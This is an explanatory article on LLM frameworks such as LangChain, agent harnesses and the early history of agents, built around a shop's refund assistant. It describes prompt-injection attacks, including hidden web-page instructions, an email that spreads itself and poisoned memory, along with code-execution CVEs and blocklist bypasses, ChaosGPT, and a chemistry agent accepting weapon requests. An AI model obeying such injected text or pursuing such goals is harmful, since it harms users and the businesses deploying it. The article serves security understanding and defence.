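# LLM application frameworks and agent-style software: what chains and agents change for safety and control

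## What a framework adds to a language model

A language model application framework is a software library of ready-made parts for building programs around a large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these libraries to build products such as customer-service assistants, document search and coding tools. Harrison Chase started LangChain, the best known of them, as a side project in the autumn of 2022, as he recalled in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025).

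In *What is LangChain?*, an introduction for IBM, Bergmann and Stryker distinguish between a model and a product, which people often treat as the same thing. In their example, ChatGPT is an application, and a GPT model is one component inside it. The model interprets a message and composes an answer, while the application handles everything else. This matters for safety because the application, not the model, connects to files, databases and payment systems.

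### A model call

A program uses a model by sending it text and getting text back, though many models also accept images. The input is called the context, and it can include instructions, the user's message, documents, descriptions of available functions and the results of earlier steps. Every model has a context window, which the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) defines in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* as the maximum number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that one call can use. Both input and output count toward this limit.

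A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes a stateless interface, in which the program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. A chatbot seems to remember what someone wrote five minutes ago because the application has just resent it. The developer can also add replies to this history that the model never produced. Anthropic now offers a beta feature that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes between requests, so the program doesn't have to resend it, but the conversation is still stored outside the model.

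A call to a language model changes nothing by itself. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), written for LangChain, lists things a bare model cannot do, including running code, looking up current information and keeping durable state. If a model outputs "I have refunded your order", that text does not move any money.

### The harness

The harness is all the software around a model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Some writers call this a "scaffold", while others use that word only for the part that exists before the model runs, such as the instructions and tool descriptions.

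The meaning of "harness" has not quite settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces the word from horse tack through software test harnesses and proposes four conditions for an agent harness: a loop, tools, active context management, and at least one control that doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A program that runs a fixed series of steps fails the first condition. Trivedy uses the word much more broadly, for all code and configuration that isn't the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also uses it for the full layer around the model, but excludes the environment on which the program acts. This boundary is the most useful for tracing responsibility, since a shop's payment system, for example, existed before anyone connected a model to it.

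The choice of harness can greatly affect what a model achieves. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent in one harness and 12 percent in another. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the scores represent only one and six completed tasks, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.

A framework supplies parts for a harness. The simplest is the prompt template, a piece of text with blanks that the program fills in for each request. Another is retrieval, in which the program searches a store of documents for passages related to the request and pastes them into the context. It usually finds them by comparing numerical representations of the texts, so a question about "sending something back" can match a page headed "Returns".

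Memory is text or state that the application saves and puts back into the context later. Bergmann and Stryker explain that a LangChain application can keep every exchange, a summary, or only the most recent few exchanges. This choice affects what the model's context will contain next time, but doesn't change the model's weights.

A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments, and the harness then runs the function. The developer first describes each function to the model by name, purpose and arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the model's input alongside the instructions and use up part of the context window. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the description before the call and the result afterwards, never the code. A function described as "checks an order" would therefore look harmless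 to the model even if its code cancelled the order.

None of this requires a framework. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start by calling the model directly, because many common designs take only a few lines of code. It also warns that a framework's extra layers can obscure the underlying prompts and responses, which makes mistakes harder to find.

### A refund assistant in three versions

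Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that the lamp in her order arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The shop would like software to help with such emails.

The first version makes a single model call. A template combines the shop's returns policy and the email into a prompt for a reply. The model returns a draft, which a clerk reads, corrects and sends. The draft may include a refund that the policy doesn't allow or a made-up delivery date. But the program has no access to orders or money, so a bad draft can cause harm only if the clerk sends it or acts on it.

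The second version is a chain, a sequence of model calls and other steps whose order the developer fixed in code. One call classifies the email as a refund request, a product question or something else, and extracts the order number. Ordinary code then looks up that order. A second call receives the email and the order record and drafts a reply for the clerk. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* calls such programs "workflows" and gives the example of a shop that routes questions about prices, refunds and returns to separate processes.

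The model's output has some influence on the path here. If the first call labels a refund request as a product question, the email goes down the wrong branch. But it can only go down branches the developer wrote, and the developer can put checks between the steps. These checks can be very crude. A LangChain demonstration chain that writes jokes tests for a punchline by looking for a question mark or an exclamation mark. For the refund assistant, a more useful check would compare the sender's address with the one on the order.

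The third version is an agent, a program that runs in a loop, with the model's output deciding each step, until it meets a stopping condition. The developer provides tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email, but does not fix the sequence in which the model uses them. For the cracked lamp, the model might look up the order, issue a refund and then send an email. If the customer has two orders that include lamps, it might send her a question first.

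| | Single call | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step | The clerk, after reading the draft | The developer, in code; the model's label selects a branch | The model's output, within limits that the harness enforces |
| Untrusted text in the context | The customer's email | The email, and parts of the order record that the customer typed, such as a delivery note | The same, plus whatever later tool calls return, such as replies from the customer |
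| What the program can change | A draft on the clerk's screen | A draft on the clerk's screen; it can also read orders | The shop's bank balance, the order's status and the customer's inbox |

Untrusted text matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. All three versions are exposed to this because they read the customer's email. As the bottom row of the table shows, a successful injection produces a strange draft in the first version but can trigger a payment in the third.

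Shops still have reasons to want the third version. A chain handles only the cases its developer foresaw, but customers write about two orders at once, or about a gift that someone else paid for. Anthropic names customer support as one of two particularly promising areas for agents, lists refunds among the actions they can take, and reports that several companies charge only for the cases their agents resolve. In the same guide, it warns of higher costs and compounding errors. For example, a program that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. An agent will do better than that only if it notices and repairs its errors instead of building on them.

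### Where text becomes action

Chase describes the tool-calling loop as now synonymous with agents. For the refund assistant it looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's email
repeat up to 10 times:
    output = call_model(context)
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop
    if the tool call passes the shop's checks:
        result = run(tool call)     # <== the model's text becomes an action
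    else:
        result = "not allowed"
    context = context + output + result
```

Up to the marked line, everything the model has produced is text, and the program could discard it without consequence. On that line, the harness extracts a function name and arguments from the text and runs the function with the shop's credentials. The last line adds the result to the context for the next model call. If the model is still requesting tools after ten passes, the loop ends and a clerk can take over.

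A developer can write "never refund more than $50" in the prompt, and the model will probably comply. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context for the model rather than an enforced rule. The check just before the marked line is ordinary code that rejects any refund above $50, whatever the model outputs.

Developers can also limit what the model chooses. OpenAI recommends not having the model fill in arguments the program already knows. For example, if the program has the order number from an earlier step, the refund function should not take one from the model. In the shop's case, a misleading email might still trigger a refund that the policy forbids, but it could not redirect the refund to a different order.

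Each pass through the loop sends the accumulated context again, so ten passes that each add 1,000 tokens send 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000, or 55,000 tokens in all. Providers reduce the expense by reusing computation for the part that hasn't changed. The context window is still a hard limit, so a harness for long tasks has to shorten the history at some point. Bolin writes that when a conversation in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passes a set length, the harness automatically replaces it with a smaller list of items that represents it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* lists this compaction among the risks of the harness, since an opaque summary makes it harder to audit what happened. A summary could also drop the $50 limit, which is another reason to keep that limit in code.

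In the pseudocode, the shop's own program controls the marked line, which is common but not universal. Anthropic offers a loop that runs tools automatically when the model calls them. Its *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers to write the loop by hand if they want a person to approve actions. Some tools, including web search and a code-running service, run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says these have usually run by the time the application receives the response, so a check in the shop's code would come too late.

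### Who supplies the parts

Even a small shop's refund agent depends on several parties:

- The model provider trains the model and, in most commercial arrangements, runs it.
- The framework maintainer looks after the library from which the developer took the loop, the templates and the rest.
- A component supplier provides a tool or a package, such as a connector to a payment service. Many such tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications discover and call tools run by separate servers.
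- The application developer assembles the program, which includes choosing its tools, writing its instructions and setting its limits.
- The deployer puts the program to use. Here that is the shop, whose money it spends.
- The user is the person the program serves, in this case the customer. She is also the source of the untrusted text. With a coding assistant, by contrast, the user is normally the one giving legitimate instructions, and the untrusted text comes from files and web pages.

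One party's limits may not apply to another party's components. For example, Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands on the user's computer, in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

One company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude, runs some of its tools and also sells a ready-made harness. By contrast, a shop may buy an assistant from a developer who controls neither the model nor the framework. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agent products and found, in *Further Details*, that most of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with other software layered on top. It concluded that no single entity in this chain bears clear responsibility.

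Security researchers track known flaws in such components with public identifiers called CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and rate their severity from 0 to 10 with CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System). A remote code execution flaw lets an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Agents complicate this category because many harnesses run code from a model on purpose. Trivedy describes a general-purpose tool for running commands as the default way to let agents solve problems that nobody built a specific tool for. If an agent has such a tool, an outsider whose text can steer the model may not need a conventional bug to run code.

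## 2022 to 2023: chains of model calls and their first security failures

Most of the refund assistant's parts are older than the frameworks that now supply them. During 2022, researchers published a series of techniques for getting better answers from a language model by changing its prompt without changing its weights. Developers who wanted to use them had to copy prompts from papers and write the surrounding code themselves. LangChain gathered several of these techniques into one library, including some that let a model's output have effects outside the conversation.

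### Techniques from research papers

Chain-of-thought prompting, a popular technique, shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model still works from memory, so it can reason from an invented fact to a wrong answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model look things up while it reasons.

The ReAct prompt contained a few hand-written examples that repeat a pattern of thought, action and observation. Given a question that takes two Wikipedia articles to answer, the model writes down what it needs to find out, followed by an action such as search[entity]. A program recognizes the action in the text, fetches the first five sentences of the article and adds them to the context, and the model writes its next thought. In the paper's notation, the model chooses its outputs from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions and L is the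 space of language. Outputs from L are only added to the context, while those from A also go to the outside environment, which returns an observation.

The results were mixed. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct got 27.4 percent of answers exactly right on HotpotQA, a set of multi-article questions, compared with 29.4 percent for chain-of-thought prompting. On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9 percent and chain-of-thought prompting scored 56.3 percent. Yao and colleagues also examined samples of failed answers and found invented facts or reasoning in 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures but in none of ReAct's. With ReAct, however, the model sometimes kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and the researchers limited runs to five or seven steps.

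ReAct did much better in a text-based game of household tasks, where it beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points. Based on experiments, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to prompt examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to the alternation of thought and action. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance. Developers probably adopted the loop simply because it let a program run a search, or anything else, partway through an answer.

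With retrieval, the application looks up information before it calls the model. Either method can add text to the context that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

Language models of 2022 were also bad at arithmetic. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a short program instead of an answer, then ran the program in a Python interpreter. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model writes code that multiplies five by three and subtracts the result from 23, and the interpreter returns 8.

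On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the program method raised the score of OpenAI's Codex model from 65.6 percent with chain-of-thought prompting to 72.0 percent. The gap grew when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. The score fell to 23.1 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, but only to 61.2 percent with the program method. In 16 of 25 cases they checked, the written reasoning stayed nearly identical when the numbers grew, so the errors came mostly from the arithmetic.

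All these questions came from research test sets, so nobody had a motive to slip something harmful into the generated program, and running it without further checks was reasonable for an experiment.

### One library for all of them

In 2022 Harrison Chase was testing machine-learning models at Robust Intelligence. At a company hackathon he built a bot that answered questions from internal documents and chat messages, according to *LangChain*, Yuan's profile for Contrary Research. At meetups he noticed that other people experimenting with language models kept building the same things. In October 2022 he released those common patterns as a Python package, which he remembers as about 800 lines long. ChatGPT came out a month later, and developers who wanted to build something similar went looking for tools.

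LangChain suited them partly because it didn't tie them to one model. If a shop builds its assistant directly on one provider's interface, it has to rewrite part of the program to switch to a cheaper model or replace one that the provider has retired. LangChain put a common interface in front of many models, so the change could be a small edit. It also saved work on integrations with databases and other services, because once somebody had written a connector, every LangChain user could use it.

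Chase also added templates, which took about five lines of code, for common applications such as answering questions from a database. Yuan reports that LangChain's stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, rose from 5,000 in February 2023 to 18,000 in April. That is fast growth for a side project, though stars are bookmarks and don't measure how many people use the software.

By the summer, developers were complaining that they couldn't see the prompts behind those five lines. A developer could just as easily use a ready-made chain without noticing that it ran generated code.

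### Running what the model wrote

LLMMathChain was a ready-made chain for mathematical questions, and PALChain was LangChain's version of the method from *PAL*. In outline, both did this:

```
question = text from the user
prompt = template + question
program = call_model(prompt)
answer = run_python(program)     # <== the model's text becomes an action
```

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains LLMMathChain step by step. A user might ask for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The chain inserts the question into a template that instructs the model to solve mathematical problems, the model returns Python code, and the chain runs the code and reports the result. The design relies on the template to keep the model to mathematics. But the user's question is part of the same prompt, so a user who instead asks for some other program may well get it.

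The last line then runs that program on the application's server, where it might read files or steal passwords. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for industry and public authorities, uses a similar mathematics website as its example, with hypothetical code that encrypts the connected database or sends its contents to the attacker. NVIDIA describes the error as a misplaced trust boundary. The developer treated the model's output as coming from inside the system, although anyone who could write into the prompt could control that output.

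The first public report of the flaw appeared in LangChain's issue tracker on January 30, 2023, and two more followed in February. NVIDIA's security testers, who had also found the flaw, requested a CVE at the end of March because it was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. NVIDIA reports that version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had found.

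The fix took several attempts. An early proposal, described in Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, replaced Python's exec function, which runs a whole program, with eval, which accepts only one expression. This stopped some of the reported attacks, but a single expression can still start another program. LangChain later used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, but GitLab's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* lists a flaw there too, patched in version 0.0.308.

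NVIDIA found the same pattern in two chains that never ran Python. One turned the user's question into a web request, which an attacker could redirect to a different address. The other turned the question into a database query, and an attacker could make the chain run their own query.

### A list of forbidden constructs

PALChain had the same defect as LLMMathChain. *GHSA-57fc-8q82-gfp3* (2023), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, again gives a severity of 9.8 and lists version 0.0.236 as the fix. In that version, PALChain began inspecting the generated program before running it and rejecting certain constructs.

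The check's list of prohibited constructs was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes how an attacker could bypass the fix for CVE-2023-36258, one of the PALChain flaw's CVE numbers, by using import. This Python statement loads other code, including code that controls the operating system, and the check did not prohibit it. After LangChain fixed this, someone found another bypass. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), which covers CVE-2024-27444, names eight more Python attributes that the check had missed.

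This kind of list is very hard to complete in Python. A program can inspect its own objects, and from almost any value it can reach functions that control the machine. An attacker needs only one route that the defender forgot to forbid.

A developer could instead list what a program may contain. The program for the problem about Olivia's bagels needs only numbers, variable names and basic arithmetic, so a checker could reject any program that contains anything else. But this would have ruled out many of the programs in *PAL*, which also used loops and more complex data. The other option is to run any code in an isolated environment with no secrets and no network access.

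In July 2023 LangChain moved every component that had a CVE into a separate package called langchain_experimental. In its post *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, LangChain explained that the library had begun as a highly experimental project and that, as it matured, it needed to separate out the riskier uses. The move left the dangerous code unchanged, but it protected developers who didn't need those components, and the new name gave some warning to those who did.

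Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, built a tool for asking questions about its product ratings. The tool used another LangChain component, which ran generated code. A vulnerability database listed a version in which the component's vulnerability was supposedly fixed. Include Security, a firm that Consumer Reports had brought in to review the design, read the source code and found that LangChain had only moved the component to the experimental package. The function meant to clean the generated code removed little more than spaces, one kind of quotation mark and the word "python" at the start. Contributors had proposed sandboxes in three separate discussions, but a housekeeping bot had closed each one without a resolution. Consumer Reports began looking for a design that didn't need to run generated code.

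Public records still disagree about whether CVE-2023-44467, a flaw in PALChain, has a fix. CSA Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024), a government alert, credits researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks with identifying the flaw, and the company reports that LangChain patched it. GitLab's entry still listed no solution in May 2026. By then, the experimental package's developers had fixed at least one more flaw of the same kind, in a chain for symbolic mathematics that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) traces to October 2023. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, now marks the package as no longer maintained.

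### Prompt injection gets a name

An attack on LLMMathChain required a model that would write whatever the user ordered, and people knew about that weakness before LangChain existed. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told the model to disregard the request and print a joke. GPT-3 printed the joke, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

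A public demonstration followed almost at once. On September 15, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

Willison modelled the name on SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that query databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, the visitor can type a username that contains a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value no matter what characters it contains.

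Willison hoped that model providers could offer separate slots for instructions and data. In an April 2023 update, he called this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model that accepted instructions and input separately, but it still followed instructions placed in the input.

The remedy doesn't carry over to language models. A database command has a strict grammar, so software can determine exactly where a value begins and ends, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens, any of which may influence what it writes next. If the shop puts quotation marks around each customer's email and tells the model that everything inside them is only a message to answer, the quotation marks and the explanation are also text in that sequence. Goodside proposed this kind of defence the day after his first examples, and another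 developer found an input that defeated it.

Removing instructions from the email wouldn't work either, because a customer may write "please ignore my last message, I've found the receipt", and the assistant should do as she asks. Her request differs from an attack in that she has the authority to make it, which the wording alone can't establish.

Some people suggested using a second model to detect attacks. That model also has to read the suspicious text, and Willison reproduces an example in which the text contains an instruction to report that nothing is wrong, and the detector follows it. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), written that same week, he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. Much of the later work on defences assumes that an agent may be misled and limits what it can do afterwards.

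### Instructions from someone else

In these early cases, the person who typed the injection was also the person using the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered applications that read text from other people, and defined indirect prompt injection. In this attack, the attacker doesn't need access to the application, and instead places instructions in a web page, email or document that the application is likely to read while serving somebody else.

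In the refund assistant, a direct injection would be a line in a customer's complaint claiming that the manager has approved a refund of three times the price. For an indirect injection, suppose the shop also sells lamps for outside sellers. A customer honestly reports a cracked lamp, and the agent opens the seller's product page to check the warranty. The seller has hidden a sentence there telling AI assistants to treat all cracks as the buyer's fault and close the case. Neither the customer nor the shop sees that sentence. The shop's $50 limit on refunds doesn't help, because the customer is wrongly denied a refund.

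Greshake and colleagues tested such attacks on applications they built. They used LangChain and ReAct prompting with an older OpenAI model, and gave GPT-4 a plain description of the tools. The applications could search, open pages, read and send email, look through an address book and save notes, but all the content was prepared and no real accounts were connected. In one test, an email containing instructions led the assistant to forward them to the user's contacts, so that they could spread to other people's assistants. In another, the assistant saved part of an injected text to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about their last conversation. It then read the saved text and followed the attacker's instructions again.

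They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Invisible text on the page got it to coax a user into giving his name and then offer a link that would send the name to the attacker. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known prompt for getting around its rules, but the same prompt worked when it came from a web page.

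These demonstrations showed that an attack could succeed but didn't measure how often it would. An attack on GitHub's code-completion tool, for example, was much less effective when Greshake and colleagues placed the injected text inside a larger program. Still, the test applications were built before Bing Chat launched, at a time when an assistant that read web pages and sent email was largely hypothetical. Within months, companies were selling similar products.

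### Live applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues then built a three-stage tool called LLMSmith to check how many real applications let a visitor run code through a prompt (*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, 2023).

LLMSmith began by searching the frameworks' source code for functions that execute code, then traced backwards through their callers to functions that an application developer would use. It found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks, and the researchers then checked the paths by hand. The final version of the study, from 2024, reports 20 flaws. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt alone. Framework developers confirmed 17 flaws, and 13 received CVE numbers.

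LangChain had five of the flaws. Auto-GPT was the only framework without any. It ran generated code inside a Docker container, an isolated environment on the same machine, though other researchers had already found a way out of that container. PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables, had its own sandbox, but Liu and colleagues bypassed it.

The researchers then searched GitHub for applications that used the vulnerable functions and had a public website, and found 24. They added 27 applications, found in app directories and on social networks, whose descriptions suggested a similar design but whose code they could not see.

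A model can make up the output of a program that never ran. To test these applications, LLMSmith therefore requested results that a model could hardly produce without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. If an application answered correctly, it had probably run code, and LLMSmith went on to try system commands.

Of the 51 applications, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. In 14, an attacker could take full control of the server, and in four of those the attacker could also gain administrator rights. Seven of the 16 could be exploited with a plain request, without any trick to bypass the model's training or a sandbox. An early version of the study reported the same results for applications but counted only 13 flaws in six frameworks, and *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) repeats those framework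 figures.

Liu and colleagues chose applications they thought likely to be vulnerable, so their one-in-three rate is not an estimate for language-model applications in general. Their attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications whose code they could read and 3 of the 27 whose code they couldn't. But few of the 34 applications where the attacks failed had good defences. Thirteen were broken and ten couldn't run code. Only two had effective protection around the code itself, which they ran in the visitor's browser instead of on the server.

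The damage could also reach other users. Liu and colleagues ran their own copy of an application and altered it to record the access keys that users typed in. It otherwise worked as before, so a user would have had no way to notice.

Developers responded unevenly to the LLMSmith reports. Eight of the framework teams replied within a day or two, but their patches often took a long time. Some application developers put protections in place within two hours, while seven reports got no answer. LangChain and LlamaIndex, another widely used framework, later added warnings about their code-running functions, which left each application developer to decide whether to use those functions. Such flaws have continued to appear. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 vulnerabilities from systems built on language models and their surrounding software.

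## 2023: Auto-GPT and the argument over whether such agents would be safer

In a chain, the developer chooses the steps before the program runs. Two programs that appeared in the last days of March 2023 left most of that choice to the model. The user typed a goal in ordinary English, and the software repeatedly called OpenAI's GPT-4, then only weeks old, to choose a step, carry it out, and choose the next one.

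Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, attributes Auto-GPT to Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who uploaded it to GitHub on March 30. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had just shared the design that became BabyAGI. Despite its name, BabyAGI was nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. But the two programs persuaded some researchers that AGI might one day be built by running a language model in a loop, and they began to argue about whether building it this way would make it safer.

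### How the two programs worked

Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a pretend co-founder for their start-ups, and he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. GPT-4 wrote the code for him. The version he put on GitHub had 105 lines of it, and worked roughly like this:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task = take the first item from tasks
    related = search(stored_results, task)
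    result = call_model(goal + task + related)
    save result in stored_results
    tasks = tasks + call_model(goal + result + tasks)    # add new tasks
    tasks = call_model(goal + tasks)                     # rank them
```

Suppose the lamp shop's owner sets the goal of finding a cheaper supplier and enters "make a plan" as the first task. The model writes a plan, and the program stores it. In a second call, the model reads the plan and adds tasks such as listing wholesalers and comparing their delivery charges. In a third call, it puts the tasks in order, and the program then repeats the process.

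The order of the three calls never changes, so each pass is a chain. LangChain's version of *BabyAGI*, built from the framework's own parts, uses one chain for each job. But the whole program is an agent, because the model writes the list that determines what the next pass will attempt.

Nakajima's original could only write text. LangChain ran its own version without tools and got a list of tasks but no concrete results. Such an agent might give the shop's owner a neat comparison of made-up prices.

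Auto-GPT had tools from the start. *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces the system message that Auto-GPT sent to the model. The message lists the user's goals and then 20 commands, including searching Google, opening a web page, deleting a file, running a Python program, posting a tweet and starting another agent. The model has to reply in a fixed format with two parts. One part, labelled "thoughts", contains its reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a summary for the user. The other contains a single command and its arguments. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context, much as in ReAct.

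The message also states that the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, and tells it to save anything important to a file at once. It tells the model to make decisions without the user's help and to avoid strategies with legal complications. These instructions were only text in a prompt, and the harness did not check whether the model's actions were legal. By default, it also did not let the program work alone. According to *Auto-GPT*, the project's README, the harness stopped after each proposed command so that the user could approve it, approve a chosen number of further commands, or quit.

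A user who found the approvals tedious could switch to "continuous mode", which removed them. The README advised against it and warned that the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorize.

### Loops and bills

Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub. People posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads, researched products or prepared podcasts. GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could already produce most of the useful results from those first weeks with a person typing the prompts. Users also saw their agents go off task, repeat finished tasks, or choose the "do nothing" command over and over.

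Weng gives several reasons for such failures. The context window was small, so an agent could lose the record of a search and run it again. The models were poor at changing a plan when something unexpected happened. They also made formatting errors and sometimes refused an instruction, so much of Auto-GPT's code only parsed the model's replies.

An agent stuck in a loop cost its user money as well as time. At its cheapest rate, GPT-4 cost about $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. An agent that sent 4,000 tokens and received 500 at each step would spend 15 cents a step. At two steps a minute, eight hours of looping overnight would cost $144. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk from these programs, although he could easily imagine agents that would be hard to control.

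A cap on the number of steps would have limited the bill but wouldn't have made the agent more likely to finish the job. LangChain's version of BabyAGI had such a cap.

### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to reach its goal and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or about 36 percent.

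Now suppose the harness detects every failed step and retries it once. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing all 20 becomes

0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95 percent.

So one retry per step could turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, with the same model. This was a good reason not to judge the approach by Auto-GPT's first month.

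That result depends on the harness detecting every failed step. If it detects only half of the failures, the chance of completing 20 steps falls to about 59 percent. Auto-GPT relied on the model to criticize its own work, and a model that writes down a made-up price may well miss the error when it checks. The price then goes into the stored results, where later steps treat it as a fact.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, which often isn't true when the model is the same and the context is nearly the same. If a retry after a failure works only half the time, the figure is about 60 percent even with perfect detection.

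Errors can also depend on each other in a way that helps. Suppose the model can handle every step of 95 percent of goals and no step of the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 95 percent, but 95 percent of runs succeed without retries, and retrying the others never works. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a task an agent can complete.

Stephen Fowler, who wrote about the risks of these systems in June 2023, compared the problem with quantum computing. Theorems in that field show that error correction can make a large circuit reliable as long as each part's error rate is below a threshold. But the theorems usually assume errors occur at random across the circuit, while different language models, or copies of the same one, probably make many of the same mistakes. Fowler left open whether this would cripple such agents in practice.

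The arithmetic also leaves out the harm a retry can cause. Retrying a web search is harmless, but if the refund assistant issues a refund and the confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay the customer twice. Partly because of failures like this, developers wanted more control over individual steps, which LangChain later gave them with LangGraph.

### ChaosGPT

Someone soon gave a copy of Auto-GPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and named it ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about people, but got no further. Users typed in Auto-GPT's goals, so ChaosGPT's creator did not need to build a new kind of program.

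Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, saw ChaosGPT as a warning. He argued that it was too stupid to get very far, but that every improvement to the model or the software around it would make the next such agent more capable. He thought that breaking a goal into subtasks, remembering them and checking on progress were central to human intelligence, and that adding these abilities to GPT-4 had been alarmingly easy. He called this terrible news for the pace of AI capabilities and expected an internet full of such programs within a year.

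An experiment that Weng summarizes gave some support to the worry about misuse. Researchers asked a chemistry agent to make substances from a list of known chemical weapons. It accepted 4 of 11 requests and refused the other 7, 5 of them only after searching the web, presumably because the search results revealed what the substance was. With different tools, the same model might have refused less often.

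Some people who feared advanced AI were glad that Auto-GPT had appeared so soon. They reasoned that developers would eventually turn language models into agents anyway. Weak agents would cause small accidents and give people time to react, but if everyone waited, the first agents would run on much more powerful models. This argument assumes that nobody could have prevented agents, and one critic pointed out that the main evidence for that was Auto-GPT itself. Governments and safety researchers had hardly tried to stop anyone from building agents.

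Herd later wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. Agents had trouble reading web pages until models could process them as images, and the large companies had put more effort into improving models than into improving agents. He still thought such agents were likely to be the first dangerous AGIs. He seems to have predicted the direction of development better than its timing. By 2025, coding agents such as Codex had made the loop an ordinary part of commercial software.

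### The case for lower risk

The post that called the new agents terrible news also predicted that they could make parts of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) much easier, because their goals and reasoning were in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) developed this into a full argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model plus files of sentences that function as its beliefs, desires and plans, and give Auto-GPT and BabyAGI as examples.

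Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of four propositions. Each probability assumes that somebody builds AGI and that the earlier propositions are true. They judge that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". They then try two readings of those words.

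| Proposition | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is very unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that lacks this safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems receive inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
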